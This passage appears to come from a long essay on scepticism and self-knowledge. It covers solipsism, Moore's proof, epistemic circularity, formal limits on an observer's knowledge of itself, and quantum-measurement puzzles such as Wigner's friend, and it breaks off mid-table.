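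Even a feeling of time passing would not prove that anything had changed. Santayana argued that a single unchanging experience could include a sense that one thing had just followed another, much as a painting can show a horse galloping although nothing in it moves. A thorough sceptic therefore has to give up belief in change as well as in the past.

Santayana thought that solipsism of the present moment was consistent and honest, though very hard for people to maintain. The solipsist also cannot argue for this view. An argument takes time, and anyone who reaches its conclusion has to remember that the earlier steps were sound. If she trusts only the present moment, she may believe that nothing else exists, but she cannot trust her memory of having had a reason to believe it.

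The parity argument therefore defeats a selective doubt, in which someone rejects the senses because nobody can certify them but keeps memory, which nobody can certify either. The doubter might reply that people can think without trusting their senses but not without memory. That difference is real, but it shows only that the doubter needs memory, not that memory is reliable.

The argument does not prove realism. Even if the senses and memory are on a par, both may be unreliable, so someone can respond by doubting everything equally. They can also respond by finding some other fault in the senses that memory does not share.

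### Whether self-knowledge is an exception

Descartes would have said that consciousness of one's own thoughts does not belong in the table. Reid observed in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* that Descartes exempted it from the doubt he applied to every other faculty. The exemption seems fair for the belief that thinking is going on, since doubting that belief is itself thinking.

The eighteenth-century German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg thought that even "I think" claimed too much. He suggested that we should say "it thinks", as we say "it is lightning". The "it" in that phrase does not refer to a thing that produces the lightning, and perhaps no "I" produces the thinking. Descartes could answer that a thought needs a thinker, just as a dance needs a dancer, but he would have to trust his reasoning to rely on this general principle. Even if he is right, it does not follow that the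 same thinker lasts from "I think" to "I am".

People are also supposed to know much more by introspection than that they are thinking. For example, they should easily be able to tell whether they feel their shoes when they aren't paying attention to them, a question Schwitzgebel (2007) examines in *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?* The psychologist William James and the philosopher John Searle held that people constantly experience a great many things at the edge of their attention, while the psychologist Julian Jaynes and the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people experience only a few things at a time. Schwitzgebel doubts that James's and Jaynes's experiences differed this much, so at least one of them was probably wrong about his own.

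A child may think the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever she opens the door. Likewise, you can feel your feet whenever you check, but checking may cause the feeling, so checking more carefully does not settle whether you feel them the rest of the time.

To avoid this problem, Schwitzgebel gave people beepers to wear during the day and asked what they had been experiencing just before each beep. He asked some whether they had been experiencing anything at all, and others only about what they saw, the far right of their vision, touch, or their left foot. Most of those asked about experience in general or about vision reported seeing something in every sample. Reports of touch and of things at the edge of vision were less common. Schwitzgebel is unsure how to interpret these results, partly because people had to remember the moment before the beep.

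People can also be wrong about their own choices. In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Each person saw 15 pairs, and in three cases the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. The participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Counting those who later said they had suspected something raises the figure to no more than about a quarter.

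Many explained a choice they had not made. One man said he had picked a woman because he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually pointed to was not wearing any. The psychologists called this choice blindness. When Hall and his colleagues ran a similar test with jam and tea in a supermarket in 2010, shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

The man with the photograph was wrong about what he had chosen a few seconds earlier, and so presumably about why, but he really did seem to see earrings. The experiments do not show that people were wrong about what they were experiencing, so a solipsist can still say that her present experience is beyond doubt. But she has to leave out her reasons, her preferences and anything she was feeling a moment ago, which brings her back to Santayana's present moment.

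A solipsist could also object that psychologists discovered choice blindness by using their eyes, and that she does not believe psychologists exist. This objection is fair, because the experiments are evidence only for people who already trust the senses. They show those people that introspection is also fallible, so it would be odd to use it as the standard for judging the senses.

### Moore's two hands

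In a 1939 lecture, the Cambridge philosopher G.E. Moore offered to prove that external things exist. He held up his hands and said "Here is one hand" as he gestured with the right, "and here is another" as he gestured with the left. Since two hands existed, he argued, at least two external things existed. He said he could prove it in countless other ways.

Moore meant his proof seriously. He thought a good proof had to meet three conditions: its premises must differ from its conclusion, the person giving it must know the premises are true, and the conclusion must follow. He compared his proof to showing that a page contains three misprints by pointing to them one at a time. He admitted that he could not prove he had hands, since that would have required proving he was not dreaming, but he thought people know many things they cannot prove.

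The sceptic will say that Moore relied on his senses to establish his premises, just as I relied on mine to check the goldfinch. James Pryor argues that Moore's experience of his hands still gives him a reason to believe that he has hands, and therefore that external things exist, even if this reason will not persuade anyone who doubts the senses. Crispin Wright, by contrast, argues that Moore's experience supports belief in his hands only if he is already entitled to take the external world for granted, so the proof adds nothing to that entitlement.

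Moore had a better argument in some earlier lectures. He said he was surer that the pencil in front of him existed than he was of the philosophical principles that supposedly showed he could not know it. This does not certify the senses either, but it shows that the sceptic relies on premises too. One of them, which nobody has independently proved, is that we should not trust a source of belief without independent proof.

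### A fuel gauge that passes its own test

If Moore may rely on his senses to support his senses, it is hard to say what other circular arguments we should allow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable, but she believes whatever it indicates. To find out whether it is reliable, she looks at the gauge, sees that it reads "full", and concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right this time. She repeats this many times as the needle goes down, finds the gauge right every time, and concludes that it is very reliable.

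Roxanne has obviously learned nothing about the gauge. If the needle had been stuck on "full", her notes would have shown just as good a record. We can put this in terms of the odds that I used for Schwitzgebel's spreadsheet:

P(perfect record, if the gauge is reliable) ÷ P(perfect record, if it is broken) = 1 ÷ 1 = 1

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however often she looks.

The gauge in Vogel's story happens to be reliable, which is a problem for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source. Roxanne's beliefs about the tank come from a reliable gauge, her beliefs about the needle come from good eyesight, and generalising from many cases is usually reliable. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she knows the gauge is reliable, and Vogel concluded that the theory is wrong.

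We could avoid this result by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. But to find out whether a source is reliable, we have to know that some of the information it provides is true. We could check this against a second source, but we would first have to know that the second source was reliable, and we would eventually run out of sources. The ancient Greek sceptics called this the problem of the criterion. The requirement seems to make knowledge impossible, but knowledge seems too easy without it.

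Roxanne could solve her problem by adding a measured can of petrol and watching the needle. Because the gauge could fail this test, passing it would be some evidence that the gauge is reliable. We have no independent check like this for the senses as a whole, but we can test them against each other. These tests could also fail, for example if we reached for a cup that looked solid and felt nothing.

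Alvin Goldman's work suggests that checking our perceptions against one another can detect random errors but not systematic ones. If eyesight went wrong at random, you would see a cup on the table, then a kettle, then a duck, and you would soon stop trusting your eyes. That the senses mostly agree is therefore some evidence that they do not go wrong at random. But if they went wrong systematically, they would agree just as well. Descartes's demon and the computer that feeds a brain in a vat both deceive systematically, so these checks cannot detect them.

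### Where to go from there

The followers of the ancient Greek sceptic Pyrrho argued that we should suspend judgement because people disagree about everything, including which sources of belief to use in settling disagreements. Suspending judgement treats all the sources alike, as the parity argument requires. But the argument for suspending judgement is itself reasoning, so anyone who accepts it must suspend judgement about it too. The Pyrrhonists could say that the argument is like a medicine that leaves the body along with the disease. Schwitzgebel takes a milder position in *The Weirdness of the World*. He spreads his confidence over a range of strange possibilities and thinks it reasonable not to dismiss solipsism completely.

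Reid trusted all his faculties unless he had a particular reason not to. He held that their reliability is a first principle, which people know through common sense rather than by inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how they know that common sense is reliable, and the only answer seems to be that common sense tells them so. This is like trusting a guru because he says he is trustworthy, which is no better than trusting him because he says his predictions have come true. Reid's trust in his faculties is easier to defend as a starting point than as knowledge. Everyone has to start by trusting something, and if we start by trusting all our faculties, we can still use each to correct the others.

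Wittgenstein spent much of his last year and a half writing about Moore's claim to know that he had hands, in notes published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He thought Moore was wrong to say he *knew* this, but that it would be equally wrong to doubt it. Every inquiry takes some things for granted, and he compared these to the hinges on which a door turns. A chemist testing a liquid may wonder whether she has contaminated the sample, but she takes for granted that the label doesn't change every time she blinks. If she doubted that, she couldn't learn anything from any test, including a test of the label.

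The hinge account describes very well how people inquire, but it is less clear that it answers the sceptic. Wright argues that we are entitled to rely on our hinges without evidence, since refusing to do so would bring all thinking to a halt. Duncan Pritchard objects that this makes relying on them sensible in practice but gives no reason to think they are true. A sceptic can agree that we should go on using our eyes and still deny that this gives us knowledge.

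Yudkowsky, in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), accepted that justification eventually becomes circular. He proposed using his mind as well as he could to examine how it worked and whether it deserved his trust. Unlike Roxanne's test, this kind of examination can reveal that a mind is unreliable. For example, people have used memory and reasoning to discover that vivid memories are often false, and have learned to trust them less.

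A mind that checks its own reasoning can pass even when it deserves to fail. Yudkowsky imagined creatures who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions nearly always fail. Asked why they keep reasoning this way, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their standards is an excellent reason to expect it to work next time. Yudkowsky wrote that one lesson is not to be born with such bad assumptions, but he doubted that this would satisfy philosophers.

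## Formal limits on an observer's knowledge of itself

Even a perfect reasoner could not learn everything about itself. Physicists and logicians have proved several theorems to this effect, each with its own assumptions. In the physical theorems, an observer is any system that keeps a record, whether a brain or an automatic device. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, stresses that the observer's consciousness plays no role.

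### A coin in a box

*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system develops.

Suppose a sealed box contains only a coin and a memory chip that holds either 0 or 1. The box is the larger system and the chip is the observer. The box can be in four states:

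| State of the box | Coin | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| A | Heads | 1 |
| B | Tails | 1 |
| C | Heads | 0 |
| D | Tails | 0 |

We find the observer's own state by taking the state of the whole box and ignoring everything except the chip. To learn about the box, the observer has to work backwards from its reading to the states of the box that are compatible with that reading. A reading of 1 is compatible with both A and B, so an observer with that reading can't tell whether the box is in A or B.

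In general, let s₁ and s₂ be two different states of the whole system, and let R(s) be the observer's part of state s. If R(s₁) = R(s₂), the observer has the same record in both states and will draw the same conclusions from it. Two such states exist whenever something in the whole system can vary while the observer stays the same.

A bigger memory does not help, because a chip with n bits can hold 2ⁿ different records, but the box then has 2 × 2ⁿ states, since the coin can be heads or tails for each record. Somebody outside the box could open it and look at the coin, so the theorem does not identify any fact that nobody can know. But that person also belongs to a larger system and cannot distinguish all of its states.

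The same reasoning applies to a person if we treat the part of the brain that keeps track of the person as the observer. A person's model of themselves leaves out most of the detail, so it stays the same across many states that differ only in that detail. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, adds that such differences can affect what the system does later, so the system cannot perfectly predict its own future. This limit comes from the missing detail, not from a paradox, and it is not very surprising, since people don't know the position of every molecule in their own heads.

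### What a record cannot contain

If a mechanism in the box always set the chip to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, states B and C would never occur, and a reading of 1 would mean heads. But the chip might also hold a 1 because the mechanism had jammed. To infer heads from a 1, the observer must already know that the mechanism works, and the chip has no room to record this.

*The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) describes observers in a deterministic toy universe of classical particles. An observer learns about an object by physically interacting with it. The model explicitly includes the observer's background knowledge of how the interaction works and which states its measuring equipment might start in, although the observer's record need not contain this knowledge.

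They found that the observer's ignorance of its equipment can limit what it learns even if its record is its own complete physical state, which they interpret as complete self-knowledge. The table shows how much such an observer can learn:

| Prior knowledge of the equipment's state | The object's state before the measurement | The object's state afterwards | Properties that a repeat measurement would confirm |
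|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Partial, such as positions but not momenta | Everything | Everything | At most half the variables |
| Complete | Everything | Everything | Everything |

In the toy universe, an observer that knows nothing about its equipment can still learn everything about an object's past state, because the equipment and the object can swap states. The observer then has the object's old state, but the object now has the equipment's old state, which is unknown. An observer with partial knowledge of its equipment can learn at most half of the object's variables through a measurement that would give the same result if repeated. This limit resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although the toy universe is not quantum.

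The limit disappears if the observer knows the equipment's exact starting state. But no process in the toy universe can make an uncertain starting state more definite, so the observer must have this knowledge from the beginning. Gonda and colleagues leave open where the knowledge might come from. Their result is a physical counterpart of epistemic circularity, since an observer can learn from a record only if it already knows something about how the record was produced.

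### Checking one's own reliability

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, argues that an observer cannot perfectly determine whether its own observations are reliable. Here an observer is perfect with respect to a property if it gives the right answer whatever state the observed thing is in.

Aerts argues that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. Suppose a robot is a perfect judge of whether its battery is low. Being a perfect judge of this is another property of the robot, and to observe that property perfectly, the robot must also be able to answer, "No, I am not a perfect judge." But if this answer is correct, the robot has judged perfectly and should have answered "yes". The problem resembles the liar paradox, in which "This sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false. Aerts concludes that the robot will fail either at judging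 its battery or at judging how well it does so.

I doubt this proof works. Judging the battery well is different from knowing whether one judges it well. A robot that often misreads its battery could correctly report that it does, just as somebody with no sense of direction can know that they have none. The proof seems to treat these two abilities as one, and the paradox depends on that step.

Aerts also argues, independently of the proof, that bringing in a second observer to check the first leads to the same regress as checking one source of belief against another.

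### A question that no device can answer

Wolpert (2007) gives a safer result in *Physical limits of inference*. He represents every device that observes, predicts or remembers by two functions, X and Y, of a complete possible history of the universe, u. X(u) is the device's setup in that history, including the question it has been asked, and Y(u) is its answer, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

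Let Γ(u) be whatever the device is supposed to find out, such as the temperature in Paris at noon. The device can infer Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is it γ?" In every history with that setup,

Y(u) = 1 if and only if Γ(u) = γ.

This definition requires more than a physical connection between two things. The temperature of a rock on the Moon depends on whether the rock is in sunlight. But Wolpert (2017) says in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that the rock does not know whether it is in sunlight, because it cannot answer questions.

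For every device, there is a yes-or-no question that it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly. One such question is "Will your answer be 'no'?" In symbols, let Γ(u) = −Y(u), so that Γ(u) is 1 when the answer is "no". To answer correctly whether Γ(u) is 1, the device would need

Y(u) = Γ(u) = −Y(u),

which is impossible, since neither 1 nor −1 is equal to its own negative.

Wolpert described a question about the future of the universe that a computer inside it cannot answer correctly. Suppose the universe is deterministic, different states never lead to the same later state, and the computer will answer at noon by showing a green light for "yes" or a red light for "no". Let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at midnight if the light was green at noon. The computer is asked, "Will the universe be outside H at midnight?" If it shows green, the universe will be inside H, and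 if it shows red, the universe will be outside H, so either answer is wrong.

A faster computer would not help, and neither would programming the correct answer into it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was therefore wrong to think that an intellect with enough knowledge of the present could infallibly predict the future, at least if the intellect is part of the universe it is predicting. The proof needs only a device whose answers are events in the universe, and does not rely on chaos or quantum mechanics.

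However, Wolpert also proved that for any given question there is a possible device that can answer it. A second computer could watch the first one's lights and correctly predict whether the universe would be in H. The first computer's failure also doesn't mean that anything about it is hidden. Suppose you agree to nod for "yes" and shake your head for "no", and someone asks whether you are about to shake your head. Either answer will be wrong, but you may still know which one you are about to give.

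Any system capable of universal computation can run a program that prints a complete description of itself, as Svozil (2016) explains in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*. This does not conflict with Breuer's theorem, because a description of a program is not a record of the present state of the whole machine. Having such a description also does not let a machine predict everything it will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

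### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which people sometimes cite to argue that no mind can be sure of itself, are about formal theories. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

*Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, a 2026 paper, states Gödel's first theorem as follows. For any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic, there is a true statement that the theory cannot prove. The second theorem is that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. Arithmetic is about numbers, not theories, but Gödel found a way to give every statement and proof a code number. "No proof in this theory ends in 0 = 1" then becomes a statement about numbers that is true only if the theory is consistent.

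In 1955 the German mathematician Martin Löb proved a related theorem. Let T be a theory of this kind, and let Pr(p) be the arithmetical statement that T proves p. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves Pr(p) → p, then T proves p.

Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves p, then p is true" only for statements p that it also proves. If T is consistent, it therefore cannot prove this for every p, because only an inconsistent theory proves everything.

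Gödel's second theorem follows if we let p be "0 = 1". Since T proves that 0 is not equal to 1, the statement Pr(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1, meaning that T is consistent. If T could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent.

Neither theorem implies that people cannot know they are sane. Sanity is not the same as consistency. A man who believes he is Napoleon could have consistent beliefs, and most sane people hold some beliefs that contradict one another. People also judge their sanity by evidence, such as whether other people hear the same voices they do, rather than by deriving it from axioms. It is also unclear whether a person's beliefs form a formal theory, because people add and drop beliefs without following a fixed set of rules.

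A theory's proof of its own consistency would not show that the theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory can prove anything, including its own consistency. A proof in another theory that we already trust would be worth having. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave such a proof for ordinary arithmetic, using a principle that ordinary arithmetic cannot prove. Someone who doubts that principle will want a further proof, but mathematicians can know that arithmetic is consistent without a proof that would satisfy every possible doubter.

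The theorems also have no bearing on whether the world is real. They are about what follows from axioms, and would be just as true if nothing existed except one mind. If a realist and a solipsist each wrote their beliefs as a formal theory with enough arithmetic, neither theory could prove its own consistency, so Gödel's theorems give no reason to prefer either view.

### A brain that studies itself

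*The paradox of the self-studying brain* (Battaglia, Servajean and Friston, 2025) also uses Gödel's theorems as an analogy. It argues that a brain studying itself is in an unusual position because it needs introspection as well as perception.

I can measure your height and mine in the same way, but not your consciousness and mine. I can look in your behaviour and brain for evidence that you are conscious. However, Battaglia and colleagues argue, "I cannot measure my own brain in a transparent (or opaque) way". For example, I could not operate on the part of my brain that controls movement, because I would lose control of the scalpel.

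On one account, the claim "I am conscious" has two versions. One is about a physical system that carries out certain functions, and only perception can support it. The other is about what it is like to be me, and only introspection can support it. Yet on one view of consciousness, both versions are about the same thing, so evidence for either should support both. On this account, the mismatch between what should count as evidence and what does may explain why consciousness seems impossible to explain in physical terms.

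The scalpel example shows less than it is meant to. I can't safely remove the part of my brain that I am using, but I can look at a scan of it. The scan will be incomplete, and slightly out of date because looking at it changes my brain, but it can still be useful.

The two kinds of evidence can also support each other. If people report pain whenever a certain pattern appears on their scans, and I find the same pattern on mine whenever I am in pain, I have some reason to think the pattern and the pain go together. Battaglia and colleagues recommend matching reports of experience with brain recordings in this way.

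### A mind with nothing outside it

These limits are a problem for any theory that explains everything else in terms of a mind that knows itself completely. A mind that is part of a larger system can't distinguish all of that system's states, and if its knowledge of itself is a simplified model, it can't distinguish all of its own states either. Idealists can avoid the problem by claiming less. Descartes needed to know only that he was thinking, and algorithmic idealism, a recent theory that takes first-person states as basic, allows that people lack full access to their own states. Relational quantum mechanics doesn't require complete self-knowledge either, and Brown (2009) notes that complete self-measurement is impossible in it.

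A solipsist can reply that her mind is not part of anything larger. Breuer's theorem would then not apply to her, because it assumes that the larger system contains something besides the observer. Without the coin, the box contains only the chip, which has two states, each with a different reading. If the solipsist says her mind is like this chip, she has to claim that she always knows everything about her mind. That is hard to believe if she has ever forgotten a name and remembered it later.

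Wolpert's theorem applies even to a solipsist, because it requires only a mind that can answer "yes" or "no". Even if nothing else existed, she could not correctly answer the question "Is my answer to this question 'no'?" But this limit matters little, since she would know what she had answered.

A solitary mind with forgotten memories would have incomplete knowledge of itself, just as people in a larger world do. So an observer can't infer from its incomplete self-knowledge that it is part of a larger world. It also couldn't settle the question by looking for the edge of the system it belongs to. *Building the Observer into the System*, a 2014 paper, uses a theorem by the computer scientist Edward Moore to argue that no finite series of observations can show that a system is independent of its surroundings.

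Using Breuer's theorem to refute solipsism would be circular, because its proof assumes that the observer is inside a larger system, which a solipsist denies. Similarly, if we assume that a box contains a coin as well as a chip, we can prove that the chip does not record everything about the box, but we can't use that proof to show that the coin exists.

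## What counts as an observer in quantum measurement

In the theorems about self-knowledge, a memory chip counted as an observer. Physicists disagree about whether it also counts as one in quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms, light and other very small things. The textbook version of the theory has a special rule for measurements but doesn't define them. Some physicists have proposed that only a conscious mind can complete a measurement. If they are right, some facts about the physical world depend on minds, and experiments might be able to show this.

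### Superposition

A half-silvered mirror reflects half of the light that hits it and lets the rest through. Light consists of particles called photons, and a single photon never splits in two. If there is a detector on each path, only one clicks for each photon, and each detector clicks half the time.

These detections suggest that the photon takes one path or the other. A physicist can then remove the detectors and use ordinary mirrors to bring the two paths together at a second half-silvered mirror, which has two exits. If the physicist blocks either path, half the photons arriving by the other leave through exit A and half through exit B. But when both paths are open and equally long, every photon leaves through exit A.

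Quantum mechanics explains this by giving each route an amplitude, which can be positive or negative. To find the probability of an exit, we add the amplitudes of the routes that lead to it and square the total:

Exit A: (1/2 + 1/2)² = 1

Exit B: (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0

The two routes to exit B cancel out. Physicists say the photon is in a superposition of the two paths. This is different from taking one unknown path, because then there would be nothing to cancel.

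### The measurement problem

The Schrödinger equation describes how amplitudes change over time. If we apply it to a detector as well as a photon, the detector also ends up in a superposition, of having clicked and not having clicked. But people only ever see one or the other. Textbooks therefore add a second rule, that a measurement collapses the superposition to a single result, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude.

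The two rules conflict because a detector is made of atoms and should obey the Schrödinger equation like everything else. This conflict is called the measurement problem. Walleghem (2026) writes in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* that it is unclear what qualifies as an observer or a measurement, and which observers should apply the second rule.

The Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, treats measuring devices as ordinary objects that always have definite results. Zwirn (2025) notes in *Are events absolute?* that the interpretation's main difficulty is saying where the quantum world ends and the ordinary world begins.

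### What a detector does without a mind

Suppose the physicist puts a device on one of the paths that records whether a photon has passed, without stopping it. The two routes to exit B now end differently, one with a record and one without. Amplitudes cancel only when two routes lead to exactly the same final state, so we now have to square them before we add them:

Exit A: (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2

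Exit B: (1/2)² + (−1/2)² = 1/2

Half of the photons now leave through exit B, whether or not anybody ever reads the record. A device with no mind therefore has the same effect that popular accounts sometimes attribute to someone looking at the particle, so ordinary experiments of this kind do not show that measurement needs a mind.

They also do not show that it doesn't. A photon with a recorded path behaves as if it had taken one path at random, but according to the Schrödinger equation, the photon and the device that recorded it are still in a superposition together. The record explains why the cancellation disappears, but not why there is only one result.

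### Consciousness at the end of the chain

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the collapse could happen anywhere in the chain of causes from the measured object to the observer, as *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018) explains. A photon sets off a detector, the detector switches on a lamp, and light from the lamp reaches a person's eye and then affects their brain. Each of these is physical, so each should join the superposition in turn, yet the person sees the lamp either on or off.

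The physicist Eugene Wigner suggested in 1961 that the superposition ends when it reaches a conscious mind. The reasoning behind this is roughly as follows:

- Every physical thing obeys the Schrödinger equation.
- Nothing that obeys the equation can end a superposition.
- Something ends it, because people see single results.
- Therefore, something that is not physical ends it, and the only candidate in the chain is consciousness.

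The first premise is doubtful because an undiscovered physical law may end superpositions in large objects. The third is doubtful too, because all the results might happen, with each version of the observer seeing only one. Von Neumann's point also makes it hard to support Wigner's view by experiment. If the predictions are the same wherever the collapse happens, a successful prediction is no evidence that it happens in the mind.

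### Wheeler's participatory universe

Wheeler based his view that later observers help determine the past on a variation of the experiment with two mirrors. He pointed out that a physicist could wait until a photon had passed the first half-silvered mirror before deciding whether to put the second one in place. With the second mirror, every photon leaves through exit A, as if it had travelled both paths. Without it, each detector clicks half the time, as if each photon had taken only one path. The physicist's decision therefore seems to determine what the photon did earlier.

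Physicists have since done this experiment, and quantum mechanics predicted the results correctly. Wheeler also imagined a much larger version using light from a distant quasar, which can reach Earth around either side of a galaxy in between. An astronomer's decision tonight would then seem to affect what a photon did billions of years ago. Wheeler called this a participatory universe and drew it as a large U with an eye on one arm looking back at the other.

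His conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. According to the Schrödinger equation, the photon is in a superposition of both paths whether or not the second mirror is there. The decision affects only what happens to the photon at the end, so nothing in its past has to change.

Wheeler thought an irreversible record, such as a dark grain on a photographic plate, was enough to complete a measurement, with no need for consciousness. People mattered to him because they communicate and give meaning to such records, but the records could exist before there were any people.

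### A theory of conscious collapse

Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, tried to develop Wigner's suggestion into a precise theory. In the simplest version, consciousness can never be in a superposition. They found that this version is false because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement stops a system from changing.

Suppose a quantum switch turns smoothly from "off" to "on" over one second. If a device measures it only at the end, the switch is always on. But if the device measures it N times at equal intervals, the switch collapses each time, and the probability that every measurement finds it off is:

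(cos² (90° ÷ N))ᴺ

This is about 78% for 10 measurements and 98% for 100. A switch under constant measurement would never turn on.

If consciousness could never be in a superposition, it would have the same effect as constant measurement. A sleeping brain that is about to wake enters a superposition of sleeping and waking, in which waking has a tiny amplitude at first. The superposition would collapse at once, almost always to sleeping, so nobody would ever wake up. For the same reason, no conscious animal could have appeared.

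In the still-viable versions of the theory that consciousness causes collapse, conscious states can briefly be in a superposition. Chalmers and McQueen combine a theory in which collapse is a gradual, random physical process with integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how much information a system holds as a whole beyond what its parts hold separately.

*Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* (2020) examines whether the rate of collapse could depend only on the amount of consciousness. One difficulty is that seeing red and seeing green may involve equal amounts of it. If only differences in amount cause collapse, a person could remain in a superposition of seeing red and seeing green, which the theory was supposed to prevent. To prevent it, the rate would also have to depend on the kind of experience.

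Chalmers and McQueen say that quantum computers could in principle test some versions of the idea that consciousness causes collapse. For example, physicists could build two circuits that differ mainly in how much information they integrate, and check whether the more integrated one loses its superposition sooner. If it did, that would be evidence that integrated information causes collapse. To conclude that consciousness causes it, we would also need to accept integrated information theory, a controversial theory that identifies consciousness with integrated information.

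### Wigner's friend

Wigner supported his view with a thought experiment. His friend is in a sealed laboratory and measures a particle's spin, which always comes out as either "up" or "down". The friend sees one result. But Wigner, who is outside, can apply the Schrödinger equation to the whole laboratory, and he gets a superposition of two situations, each with an amplitude of 1/√2:

- The spin is up, and the friend has seen "up".
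- The spin is down, and the friend has seen "down".

Wigner thought it made no sense for a person to be in a superposition, so he concluded that the friend's observation must already have ended it.

Wigner could in principle check by measuring the whole laboratory. One such measurement would give the result "yes" every time if the laboratory were in this superposition, but only half the time if the friend had made it collapse. To perform it, he would need almost perfect control over everything in the laboratory, including the friend's brain, which is practically impossible with a human being.

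One possible compromise is that Wigner's superposition only describes what he should expect to find, while the friend has seen one definite result that Wigner doesn't know about. *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations* (Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues, 2019) proved that accepting this compromise requires giving up something else.

### The Local Friendliness theorem

Bong and colleagues' thought experiment builds on one by the physicist Časlav Brukner. It uses a pair of entangled particles, which share a superposition, so the results of measuring them are correlated. Charlie measures one particle in his sealed laboratory, and Debbie measures the other in hers, far away.

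Alice is outside Charlie's laboratory and Bob is outside Debbie's. Alice chooses at random what to do. She can open the door, ask Charlie what he saw and record his answer as her own result. Or she can reverse everything that has happened in the laboratory, which erases Charlie's memory and every other trace of his measurement, and then measure the particle herself. Bob has the same kinds of choice.

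The theorem concerns three assumptions, which Bong and colleagues together call Local Friendliness:

- **Absoluteness of observed events:** what Charlie saw is a single fact, and does not hold only relative to some observer.
- **Locality:** Alice's choice has no effect on the probabilities of Bob's results, and his choice has none on hers.
- **Free choice of settings:** what Alice and Bob choose is not correlated with what their friends have already seen.

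A version with one friend is enough to show how these assumptions conflict with quantum mechanics. Suppose Bob has no friend and measures his particle directly, using one of two settings. In each round, he and Alice win if their results fit this table:

| Alice's choice | Bob's choice | They win if their results are |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Charlie | Setting 1 | Different |
| Ask Charlie | Setting 2 | The same |
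| Reverse and measure | Setting 1 | Different |
| Reverse and measure | Setting 2 | Different |

Suppose Charlie saw "up". To be sure of winning in the first two rows, Bob has to get "down" with setting 1 and "up" with setting 2. In the last two rows, Alice has to get "up" if Bob used setting 1 and "down" if he used setting 2. But locality means that her result cannot depend on Bob's choice, so they lose in one of these rows. If Bob's results follow some other pattern, they lose in one of the first two rows instead. They can therefore win at most 75% of rounds on average. The full proof shows that this limit still holds if the results are partly random.

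The argument uses all three assumptions. Charlie must have seen one definite result, even in the rounds where Alice erases it, and that result must not depend on what Alice and Bob choose later.

According to quantum mechanics, Alice and Bob can win about 85% of the time. When Alice reverses Charlie's measurement, the particles return to their original entangled state, as if Charlie had never measured anything. So if quantum mechanics applies to Charlie, at least one of the assumptions is false.

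This resembles John Bell's 1964 theorem, which sets the same 75% limit for a similar game without friends. Experiments have exceeded Bell's limit many times, and *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) reports that the best of them closed all the major loopholes. But Bell's theorem needs a further assumption, for example that the result of every possible measurement is settled in advance. Many physicists reject this because they think measurements nobody makes have no results. That objection doesn't apply to Local Friendliness, since Charlie did make his measurement.

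### Photons and small programs as friends

Bong and colleagues also carried out an experiment, published in its final form in 2020. They measured the polarisation of paired photons, which is the direction in which the light vibrates. In each half of the apparatus, a crystal sent a photon along one of two paths according to its polarisation. The path was therefore a record of the polarisation, and it served as the "friend".

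To read the friend's result, the experimenters moved a mirror into place and detected which path the photon was on. To reverse the measurement, they left the mirror out, so that the paths rejoined and the record was erased, and then measured the polarisation directly.

The experiment used three measurement settings on each side, which makes the limits for Local Friendliness looser than Bell's. With moderately entangled photons, the results exceeded Bell's limits but none of the Local Friendliness limits. With more strongly entangled photons, the results exceeded limits of both kinds.

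The experiment by Bong and colleagues refutes Local Friendliness only if a photon's path can observe something. They call it a proof of principle because few people would accept that. The two sides of the experiment were also too close together to rule out an influence between them, and the detectors missed many photons. When the results of such an experiment exceed the limits implied by the Local Friendliness assumptions, either one of those assumptions is false or the friend was not an observer.

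Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, used friends that do more with what they record. They ran the one-friend game on an IBM quantum computer, whose basic units, called qubits, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Each friend was a small program. To reverse its measurement, Alice had to undo everything the program had done since. Converted into the scores used above, the results were:

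| Friend | What it did with its first result | Rounds won |
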